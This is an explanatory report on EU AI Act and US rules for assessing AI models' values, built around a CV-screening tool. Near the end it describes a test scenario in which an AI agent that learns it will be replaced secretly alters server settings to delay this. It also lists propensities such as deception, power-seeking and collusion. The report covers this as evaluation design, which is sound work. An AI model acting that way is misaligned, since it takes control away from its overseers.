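# Assessing and auditing an AI model's values under EU law and US risk guidance

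## What it means to assess a model's values, and which rules require it

Assessing an AI model's values means gathering evidence about the priorities the model shows in how it behaves, and comparing those priorities with a law, a buyer's terms or the developer's own written rules. Developers, businesses that use AI and government buyers increasingly have to produce or judge such evidence, because EU law and US federal purchasing policy now include requirements for how AI behaves. The legal texts usually state these requirements in terms of fundamental rights, bias, systemic risk and ideological neutrality rather than a model's values, and much of the work is finding out what a test can show about any of those four concepts.

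A chatbot that screens job applicants is a useful example because nearly all the rules apply to some part of it. Suppose a software company licenses a large language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. The company adds instructions for reading CVs and scoring them against a job description, and sells the product under its own name to employers in the EU.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems mainly by use and applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" ones. The list of high-risk uses, *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". In its published examples, the European Commission counts a ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to their decision. A tool that only schedules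 interviews qualifies for an exception, and the entry doesn't cover tools that help candidates polish their own CVs.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which here is the software company. The Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The employer is the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority and has fewer duties. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that the rules may directly cover a US or UK company that uses such a tool on candidates based in the EU.

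The position is less clear if a personnel department skips the software company and puts CVs straight into a general chatbot. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a deployer that changes a general system's intended purpose, so that the system becomes high-risk, may itself take on the provider's obligations. The chatbot's own provider may also have a high-risk product if its sales material presents the chatbot as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, reads this as in effect a presumption against broadly marketed products, and observes that many providers openly mention recruitment in their marketing. The guidelines are not binding, and only the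 EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

The developer of the underlying language model has separate duties, whatever others build on it. The Act adds evaluation and risk management duties if the model counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, meaning a very capable general model. The Act presumes this status if the model's training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the EU's guidance for such models wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face the extra duties, and worried that the threshold might soon cover more companies.

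In the US, the same product faces lighter or narrower requirements. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, offers companies a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. If the customer is a federal agency, memorandum M-26-04 also applies. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the White House budget director (Vought, 2025), sets out how agencies are to buy language models that are truthful and free of ideological bias.

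### Three meanings of "values"

People who discuss these rules use "values" for at least three things. One is what the law protects. Article 1 of the AI Act names health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. For a job applicant, the most important rights are non-discrimination, privacy and data protection. These rights belong to people and exist independently of any language model.

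Several large developers publish a model specification, which describes how the model should behave and which principles take priority when they conflict. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. A specification describes what the developer intends, so an assessor can check whether the model's conduct matches it.

The values that a tester can investigate are the stable priorities that a model's behaviour shows across situations. If a model keeps favouring a confident tone over relevant experience when assessing job applicants, across different jobs and however the recruiter words the request, that preference is one of its values, whether or not anybody intended it. Calling these priorities values implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

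An assessment of a model's values can reach a different result from an assessment of the outcomes it contributes to. Suppose the developer specified that the model should judge applicants only on relevant experience, and the model does so, treating every career gap as missing experience. It has followed the specification, but the shortlist may still put women who took time off to raise children at a disadvantage, which is a concern under discrimination law. Or suppose the model is biased against foreign-sounding names, but the software company removes names from the CVs before the model sees them. The shortlist is then fair in that respect, but the model is still biased, and this could affect other products built on it.

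### Models, systems and ways of examining them

The names are removed by the system, not the model. The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built around it for a particular use, including its instructions, filters, interface and any human review. Finding no problems in one does not show that the other has none. This is difficult for the software company, which is responsible for the system but usually cannot inspect the model.

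Assessors also separate capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. The law firm BCLP, summarising the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, gives offensive hacking and the ability to evade human oversight as examples of capabilities, and discriminatory bias, lawlessness and misalignment with human intent as examples of propensities. In the screening case, working out an applicant's age from a graduation year is a capability, while marking the applicant down for their age unprompted is a propensity. One clear success proves that a model can do something, so capability testers push the model as hard as possible. Propensity testers have to measure how often the behaviour appears under ordinary conditions, because ordering a model to rank people by age doesn't show whether it would do so unprompted.

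Three words for the examining itself often get mixed up:

- An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, that measures some property of a model or system. Running a thousand pairs of CVs that differ only in the name at the top, and comparing the scores, is an evaluation.
- An audit is a structured examination, by a qualified party, of whether claims are true or standards met. An auditor might rerun the CV test, but might equally check who chose the CVs and whether the company left out an unflattering result.
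- A conformity assessment is the AI Act's own procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale.

A conformity assessment need not involve an outside assessor. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act this summer, notes that of the stand-alone uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently fall within the remit of outside assessment bodies. The company that sells the screening tool will therefore carry out its own assessment of the tool.

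### The rules and their dates

It does not have to do so yet. The Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and some of the national supervisory authorities were not yet in place.

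The standards would spell out what compliance takes in practice. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to conform with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

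The Omnibus also exempts screening tools already lawfully on the market on 2 December 2027 from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A vendor that replaces the underlying language model every few months will probably struggle to argue that the design hasn't changed significantly.

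The dates for the general-purpose rules have not changed. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties apply from 2 August 2025 and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. Developers can rely on the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show compliance, or they can show it in other ways. Working groups under Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the Code's safety chapter. Following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity.

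| Regime | Whom it binds | What they must show | Who checks | Legal force and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers, with fewer duties | That the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight | The provider itself for most stand-alone uses; outside bodies for some biometric systems and many products; public authorities once the system is on sale | Binding from 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems) and 2 August 2028 (systems in products) |
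| AI Act, general-purpose rules | Developers of general-purpose models | Documentation for every model, with some open-source exemptions; evaluation and control of systemic risks for the most capable | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Binding since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody; organisations adopt it by choice | Nothing by law; the framework recommends identifying, measuring and managing risks | The organisation, or anyone it invites | Voluntary; first version January 2023 |
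| M-26-04 | US federal agencies and, through their contracts, sellers of language models | That the model is truthful and ideologically neutral | The buying agency, partly on the seller's own evidence | Binding on agencies; issued 11 December 2025, with new purchasing policies due by 11 March 2026 |

A national authority usually checks a high-risk system. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office takes over when the same company or corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. A chatbot developer that sold its own recruitment tool would thus normally answer to the AI Office, and the software company in the example to a national regulator. Hickok (2026) criticises the US memo M-26-04 for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists 11 December 2027 as the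 day the memo lapses under its sunset clause.

Only some of these rules concern a model's own tendencies. The high-risk rules concern what happens to people. The Omnibus lists bias and unpredictable model behaviour among the risks that the requirements address, but a model's tendencies matter there as a possible cause of harm, so a provider that controls a biased model with good filters and real human review can in principle comply. The systemic-risk rules, as the Code details them, cover the model itself, including its propensities, before anyone has built a hiring tool or anything else on it. Providers of less capable general-purpose models have mostly paperwork duties. M-26-04 also concerns tendencies, but only two. The Washington Examiner, in *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, reported that sellers must measure and disclose political bias in their models, and a model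 can fail on that count without having harmed anyone. NIST's framework covers both behaviour and its effects, and largely lets the organisation choose what to measure.

### How training shapes what a model tends to do

Assessors can check compliance with a rule about effects, at least roughly, by looking at who got an interview. It is harder to apply a rule about tendencies because of how developers make these models.

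Developers usually begin training a network by having it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage of text. They then adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. After many repetitions over a large part of the written internet, the network can continue almost any kind of text, including both fair-minded and prejudiced reference letters, because people have written both.

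The developer then narrows this range. Staff or contractors write examples of good answers for the model to imitate. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, people or other models score them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The specification often guides the scoring, but a high-scoring answer is not always a good one. If the people scoring tend to prefer agreeable answers, the model becomes agreeable, even when the specification calls for candour. The training examples also cover only a small fraction of the situations the model will encounter. Nobody decided how the model would extend them to, for example, an unusual CV from a country that hardly appears in the data.

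The software company may also train the model further on an employer's past hiring decisions. If that employer mostly hired men, the model can learn that pattern even if nobody wrote it down.

A language model contains no written rule about its values that an inspector could look up. The code that runs it is fairly short and generic, and the same code would run a fair model or a prejudiced one. The difference lies in the weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, no single one of which stands for "prefers younger applicants". Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, can link some internal patterns to recognisable concepts, but they cannot yet produce a full list of a model's tendencies. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law for the public, says rules are needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system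 reached a decision, which may make it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for instance in hiring.

Asking the model about its priorities does not solve this problem, because its answer also comes from its training, and developers often train models on such questions. A model can describe equal treatment faultlessly and still score two otherwise identical CVs differently because of the applicants' names.

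## Showing that a high-risk system respects fundamental rights

The AI Act's high-risk rules concern effects on people, so the provider has to assess the finished system rather than establish the values of the model inside it. The software company with the CV-screening tool must classify it, manage its risks, check its data, write instructions, plan for human oversight, measure accuracy, document all of this, sign a declaration and then monitor the tool in use. The Act's articles are fairly clear about what to examine at each stage but seldom specify how good the result has to be.

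### Classification and risk management

Classification under Article 6 depends on what a tool is for, so a ranking tool's fairness doesn't affect whether it is high-risk. A provider can claim an exemption for a tool on the Annex III list if it concludes that the tool poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Act rules out this exemption for any system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their CVs is almost certainly profiling. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the Commission tried and failed to drop the registration duty through the Digital Omnibus.

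The meaning of "significant risk" is still open to argument. The Commission took comments on its draft classification guidelines until July 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the final version is planned for the end of the year.

*Article 9* of the amended Act, on risk management, requires the company to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the tool's intended use. The company must also assess the risks of foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter treating a score as a final decision. It must remove or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give employers the information they need. The article covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design or information, so it does not cover a manager's prejudice at the interview stage.

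Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who judges it or by what measure. The company must also test the tool before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the tool's purpose, but the article gives no figures for these. In practice, the company sets its own pass mark, provided it does so before seeing the results.

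CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from two of the EU's official standards bodies, would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft follows the tradition of product safety, which treats risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. This works reasonably well for a machine that might crush a hand, but it is much harder to rate the severity of losing a job interview because of one's surname. The draft's annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights is "informative", so it offers guidance but adds no requirements.

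### Data and bias

Under *Article 10*, the data sets for training, validating and testing a high-risk system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The provider must examine them for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The system's intended purpose determines how representative the data must be. For example, a data set suitable for screening applicants for warehouse jobs in Denmark may not be suitable for screening nurses across the EU.

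Article 10 concerns data, and a model can learn a prejudice from data that looks balanced. Examining the data sets therefore cannot replace testing the scores that the tool produces. The duty to test them comes mainly from Article 9 and from Annex IV, which requires the provider to document how it measured potentially discriminatory impacts.

The software company also has a practical problem, since it never saw the language model's training text. The amended Act requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The Act doesn't specify how much access is enough, so the outcome probably depends on bargaining power, and a small software company has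 little of it against a large model developer.

Testing for bias often requires knowing which applicants belong to which group. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of data and normally forbids their use. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing results by sex or age needs no exemption from this ban, although the ordinary data protection rules still apply.

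The Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved that permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council reason in the recitals that a deployer's actions can also cause bias, and that systems outside the high-risk category can discriminate too. They also wanted providers to be able to start this work before the high-risk duties apply. The article expressly creates no obligation for the newly included groups to test for bias.

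The processing must be strictly necessary, and the provider must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Pairs of invented CVs can show whether changing a name changes the score, but not whether real applicants from one group do worse because their careers have tended to follow a different course. This limitation is probably the best argument for using real data. The provider must also secure the data, limit its reuse and delete it once the bias has been corrected, if not earlier.

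Another condition forbids passing the data to other parties. Read literally, it stops an employer that has recorded its applicants' ethnicity from sending the individual records to the software company. The employer could presumably still report totals, such as how many applicants from each group the tool selected.

### Instructions, oversight and accuracy

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must give the employer, but not the applicants, instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of people. The Act doesn't specify how narrowly to define these groups. If a report gives results only for women and for older applicants, a problem that affects only older women can go unnoticed.

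*Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The design must let a recruiter understand the tool's limits, interpret a score correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the tool. The provider must also help recruiters stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The article also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, and with exceptions for police and border control.

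A recruiter can have the override button that the article calls for and still accept every ranking in an afternoon of 400 CVs. A company could test whether its oversight works by inserting some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many the recruiters correct. The Act does not require this test, but the result would be much better evidence than showing that the button exists.

*Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy", robustness and cybersecurity, and obliges the provider to declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity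 rules of Article 15 and in the separate ones for general-purpose models.

Hiring poses a more basic problem, because measuring accuracy requires a right answer to compare the tool's output with. If the right answer is whom the employer hired in the past, a highly accurate tool will reproduce any prejudice in those decisions. If it is how well people performed once hired, there is no data on applicants the employer turned down.

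### Documentation, conformity assessment and monitoring

Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for design, testing, data management, incident reporting and responsibility within the company. Its requirements concern almost entirely the organisation rather than the tool's behaviour. Under the Omnibus, a company may scale the effort to its size, but it may not lower the level of protection.

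Of the high-risk rules, the technical documentation requirements come closest to addressing the model's values. Annex IV requires the provider to explain the main design choices and "what the system is designed to optimise for", describe the foreseeable sources of discrimination, and include signed and dated test reports. A company that tuned its tool to imitate past hiring decisions must document that. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms use a simplified form and extends this option to "small mid-caps", which Orrick describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees that also fall below certain financial limits.

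Article 43 requires the company to assess the hiring tool's conformity itself, through internal control. The company verifies its quality management system, checks its documentation against the requirements, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Regulators can ask for the documentation once the tool is on sale.

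The rule is stricter for biometric systems, whose providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. For AI in products such as medical devices, the assessment forms part of the product's existing approval procedure. The Commission can adopt a delegated act to extend outside assessment to hiring tools and other stand-alone uses, after considering how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

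A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use. The employer holds most of the useful data, including who got an interview, so the contract between them is important. The article sets no threshold for how large a change in the results should prompt action. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Providers must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory shortlist could therefore qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

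### A hiring tool with unequal selection rates

Suppose the company tests its tool on 2,000 past applicants. The tool selects 300 of the 1,000 in group A and 225 of the 1,000 in group B, so the selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher one, is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75.

Some of that gap could be luck, since another 2,000 applicants would give slightly different numbers. The standard error of the gap measures this variation:

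√(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.225 × 0.775 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0196

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.8 points, and so a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.7 to 11.3 points. Zero is well outside the interval, so chance is a poor explanation. With only 200 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval would run from about −1 to 16 points, and the company couldn't rule out chance.

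The AI Act sets no pass mark for the ratio between groups' selection rates, so no ratio automatically passes or fails in the EU. Many people in the field would still compare this example's ratio of 0.75 with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule from US federal guidelines of 1978. As a rule of thumb, with exceptions in both directions, those guidelines treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. New York City's bias-audit law also uses impact ratios. The 95% interval for the ratio in this example runs from about 0.65 to 0.87, so the test can't establish whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8.

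EU discrimination law sets no fixed threshold either. An apparently neutral practice is indirectly discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. In the Seymour-Smith case of 1999, the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition. The Court thought that these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller share of women qualified, but it left the decision to the national court and added that a smaller gap might count if it persisted for a long time. The gap of 8.5 points was larger than the hiring tool's, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.89, so a lawyer could argue either way about the tool's figures.

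The choice of measure can also change whether the tool appears to discriminate. Suppose that 400 applicants in group A and 300 in group B meet the requirements of the job, and that everyone the tool selects is among them. The tool has then selected 75% of the qualified applicants in each group, so by that measure it treats the groups identically, even though the impact ratio is still 0.75. The strength of this defence depends on how "qualified" is defined. A definition that requires ten unbroken years of experience would bring back the problem with career gaps.

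The company must be able to defend its choices to a regulator, and its file should record at least the following:

- The groups it compared, the source of the data, and why it needed any special-category data.
- The measure and the threshold it chose before the test, and why they suit this kind of hiring.
- The result with its margin of error, and what the company found out about the cause, such as a scoring rule that penalises career breaks.
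- The changes it tried, how far each one narrowed the gap, and what each did to accuracy.
- Who accepted the remaining gap and on what grounds, what the company told employers about it, and what result in live use would lead the company to reopen the question.

If the company had set its threshold at 0.8, it could not lower the threshold to 0.7 after seeing the result and then report a pass. A company that never set a threshold has breached Article 9 even if its tool selects both groups at the same rate.

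### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

The provider's file describes the tool in general, but some deployers must also assess how it will affect people in their own setting. *Article 27* requires this of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that buys the CV-screening tool must therefore carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it, but a supermarket chain need not. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services, so a private hospital could be covered.

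The council has to describe how it will use the tool and how often, who it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, and the arrangements for human oversight. It also has to say what it will do if that harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results. The article sets no level of harm at which the council must give up the plan, and the authority doesn't have to approve the assessment before the council uses the tool.

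Much of the fundamental rights impact assessment overlaps with the assessment that data protection law may already require. Under the Omnibus, a deployer can refer to that document or copy in the relevant parts, and the AI Office is to provide a questionnaire template with an automated tool. This saves work, but data protection assessments tend to focus on privacy and security, and a council that copies one in may give discrimination too little attention. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) counts 23 fundamental rights that the Act identifies and argues that AI can affect others as well. The paper pays particular attention to people who are vulnerable for several reasons at once.

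Member states may be free to require more of public-sector deployers. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a law journal article, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for these deployers, whereas the Act fully harmonises the duties of providers so that products can circulate freely. If that is right, a member state could bar its public employers from using any tool with an impact ratio below 0.9, but it could not impose the same limit on all providers.

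### Where the standards stand

Providers hope that harmonised standards will fill the gaps in the Act. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is drafting them. Its quality management standard, EN 18286, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It gives companies a recognised way to organise their work under Article 17, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it "changes everything". But a company can have exemplary procedures and still sell a tool that discriminates, and the standards most relevant to discrimination are unfinished.

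Danish Standards, which runs the committee's secretariat, reports the status of most of the drafts as of July 2026 in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists two further parts of the trustworthiness framework as under development.

| Standard | Subject | Main article | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
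| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | With the Commission in July; consultation expected in September 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | 10 | With the Commission in July; consultation expected in September 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Transparency; human oversight | 13 and 14 | Under development |
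| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | 15 | Consultation finished; new vote to follow |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |

EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about a year after its public consultation began. At the same pace, the bias standard would arrive in the autumn of 2027, weeks before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools. Providers can comply without a standard, but they then have to show for themselves that they meet the requirements. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to meet the high-risk requirements, as the law firm Heuking notes in *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026).

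### Whether standards bodies can settle questions of value

Some critics think that standards bodies should not be filling these gaps. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the University of Oxford, argue in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) that terms such as fairness and transparency raise hard questions of value. In their view, if standards bodies answer these questions, unelected experts decide them in technical discussions that the public can hardly follow. If the bodies only record existing consensus, the standard gives a false sense of safety and leaves developers to decide what fairness requires.

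In the hiring example, a committee that required similar selection rates for all groups would reject the tool, and one that required equal treatment of qualified applicants would approve it. The committee can't use statistics to decide which of the two to require. Whichever it chose, a provider that followed the resulting standard would have a legal presumption that its tool complies.

The committee's working methods have also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a complaint about the Commission's role. The complainant had earlier questioned the Commission about transparency and the mix of experts in JTC 21. In October 2025, to save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft which does well in its public consultation can skip the final formal vote. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure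 as exceptional and temporary, and says that comments from the consultation will be held for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure, which also involved a smaller drafting group, could undermine consensus.

The process has some safeguards. National members approved EN 18286, the first standard, in a formal vote rather than through the shortcut. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, took part in the drafting from the beginning. The Commission also checks the substance of each standard against the Act before citing it, according to its *General FAQ*. These safeguards make a standard less likely to contradict the law, but they are less useful where the law has left the question open, because the Commission then has little to check the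 standard against.

A more promising reply is to limit what standards decide. A standard can fix the procedure, such as which tests to run and what to record, and require the provider to disclose the results, while leaving legislators and courts to set the threshold. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose something similar, with standards setting minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting so that those with the legal authority to decide have the information they need.

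The draft on risk management would require providers to set criteria and keep records, but it leaves the acceptable level of risk open. The Act doesn't set that level either, and discrimination law does so only case by case, usually after an applicant has sued an employer. Until then, the provider decides. The technical documentation goes to regulators and notified bodies, not the public, and an applicant whom the tool rejected has no general right to see which threshold the company chose. The bias standard may narrow the provider's discretion, since its title refers to "measures and requirements" as well as concepts. If it prescribes one measure of fairness, the objection about legitimacy will apply fully to that choice. If it offers a list, providers will be able to pick the measure on which their tool does best.

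## Assessing a general-purpose model under the EU Code of Practice

The developer of the language model underneath the CV-screening tool has to assess it before anyone knows whether it will read CVs, write software or answer medical questions, whereas the company that sells the tool assesses a finished product. The AI Act states the model developer's duties briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out steps for meeting them. The Code also comes closer than the rest of these EU rules to addressing a model's values directly, because it lists "misalignment with human values" among the tendencies a developer should consider.

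### Articles 51 and 55 and the Code's legal standing

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives the wording as it stood on 27 July 2026. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have such capabilities, but its developer can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisers. Whether the extra duties apply therefore depends on what the model can do or how widely people use it, not on its tendencies.

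Article 55 gives the developer four duties. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. It must report serious incidents, and it must protect the model and the hardware that runs it against attack. The article doesn't mention values or propensities. Its second paragraph, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets developers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard exists.

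The European Commission publishes the official text of the Code, in three chapters, on its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The page describes the Code as a voluntary tool that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, have confirmed as adequate. Only the Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

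Samwald and colleagues state in the chapter's opening objectives that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A company could therefore complete every step and still be found in breach of Article 55. But the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty, and the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

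The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Several of the smaller signatories probably have no model above the threshold, so the safety chapter wouldn't apply to them. Meta and the large Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

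A company that does not sign the Code still has the same duties under Article 55. It must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means", and the Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. In practice, the Code is therefore likely to be the benchmark for these companies too.

### Identifying risks and building scenarios

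A signatory first writes a Framework, a standing document that explains how it assesses systemic risks, what level of risk it accepts and who in the company is responsible. The Framework must also estimate when the company's models will reach the next level of risk. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the Framework.

The company then carries out a full assessment of each model before release, with lighter tests, often automated, during development and afterwards. The full assessment starts with a list of risks. Four of them are compulsory:

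- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier.
- Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Large-scale cyberattacks that the model makes possible.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives risks to non-discrimination and privacy as examples. A risk stays on the list if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products people build on the model.

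At this stage, a developer could remove discrimination in hiring from its list of risks. Suppose the language model marks down CVs with foreign-sounding names. Much weaker models can do the same, so the developer could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and leave it to the makers of hiring tools. A regulator could reply that thousands of employers rely on this model because it is so capable, and that its bias now affects applicants across the EU. The Code partly supports this reply, since it treats a risk that grows with a model's reach as more likely to be systemic. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also names threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks. A developer that leaves discrimination out would be wise to record why.

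For each risk on the list, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. The Code lets the developer decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. A scenario for loss of control might involve an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. The agent manages a company's servers, learns from an email that its operator plans to replace it, and quietly changes the settings to delay the replacement. Testers can turn a scenario this specific into a test by building a simulated server, writing the email, and adding a way to detect the change.

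### The ten propensities and loss of control

To work out where a risk might come from, the developer considers the model's capabilities, its propensities, and circumstances such as its access to tools. Appendix 1.3.2 of the chapter lists ten propensities:

1. Failure to act as people intend.
2. Misalignment with human values, "e.g. disregard for fundamental rights".
3. A tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive.
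4. A tendency to "hallucinate" (make things up), to produce misinformation or to obscure where information came from.
5. Discriminatory bias.
6. Unreliable performance.
7. Lawlessness.
8. "Goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to changes in its goals, or "power-seeking".
9. "Colluding" with other AI models or systems.
10. Poor coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems.

The list is open-ended, and the Code treats these propensities as possible sources of systemic risk rather than as risks in themselves. A developer has to consider whether bad values in its model could contribute to large-scale harm, but it doesn't have to prove that the model's values are good.

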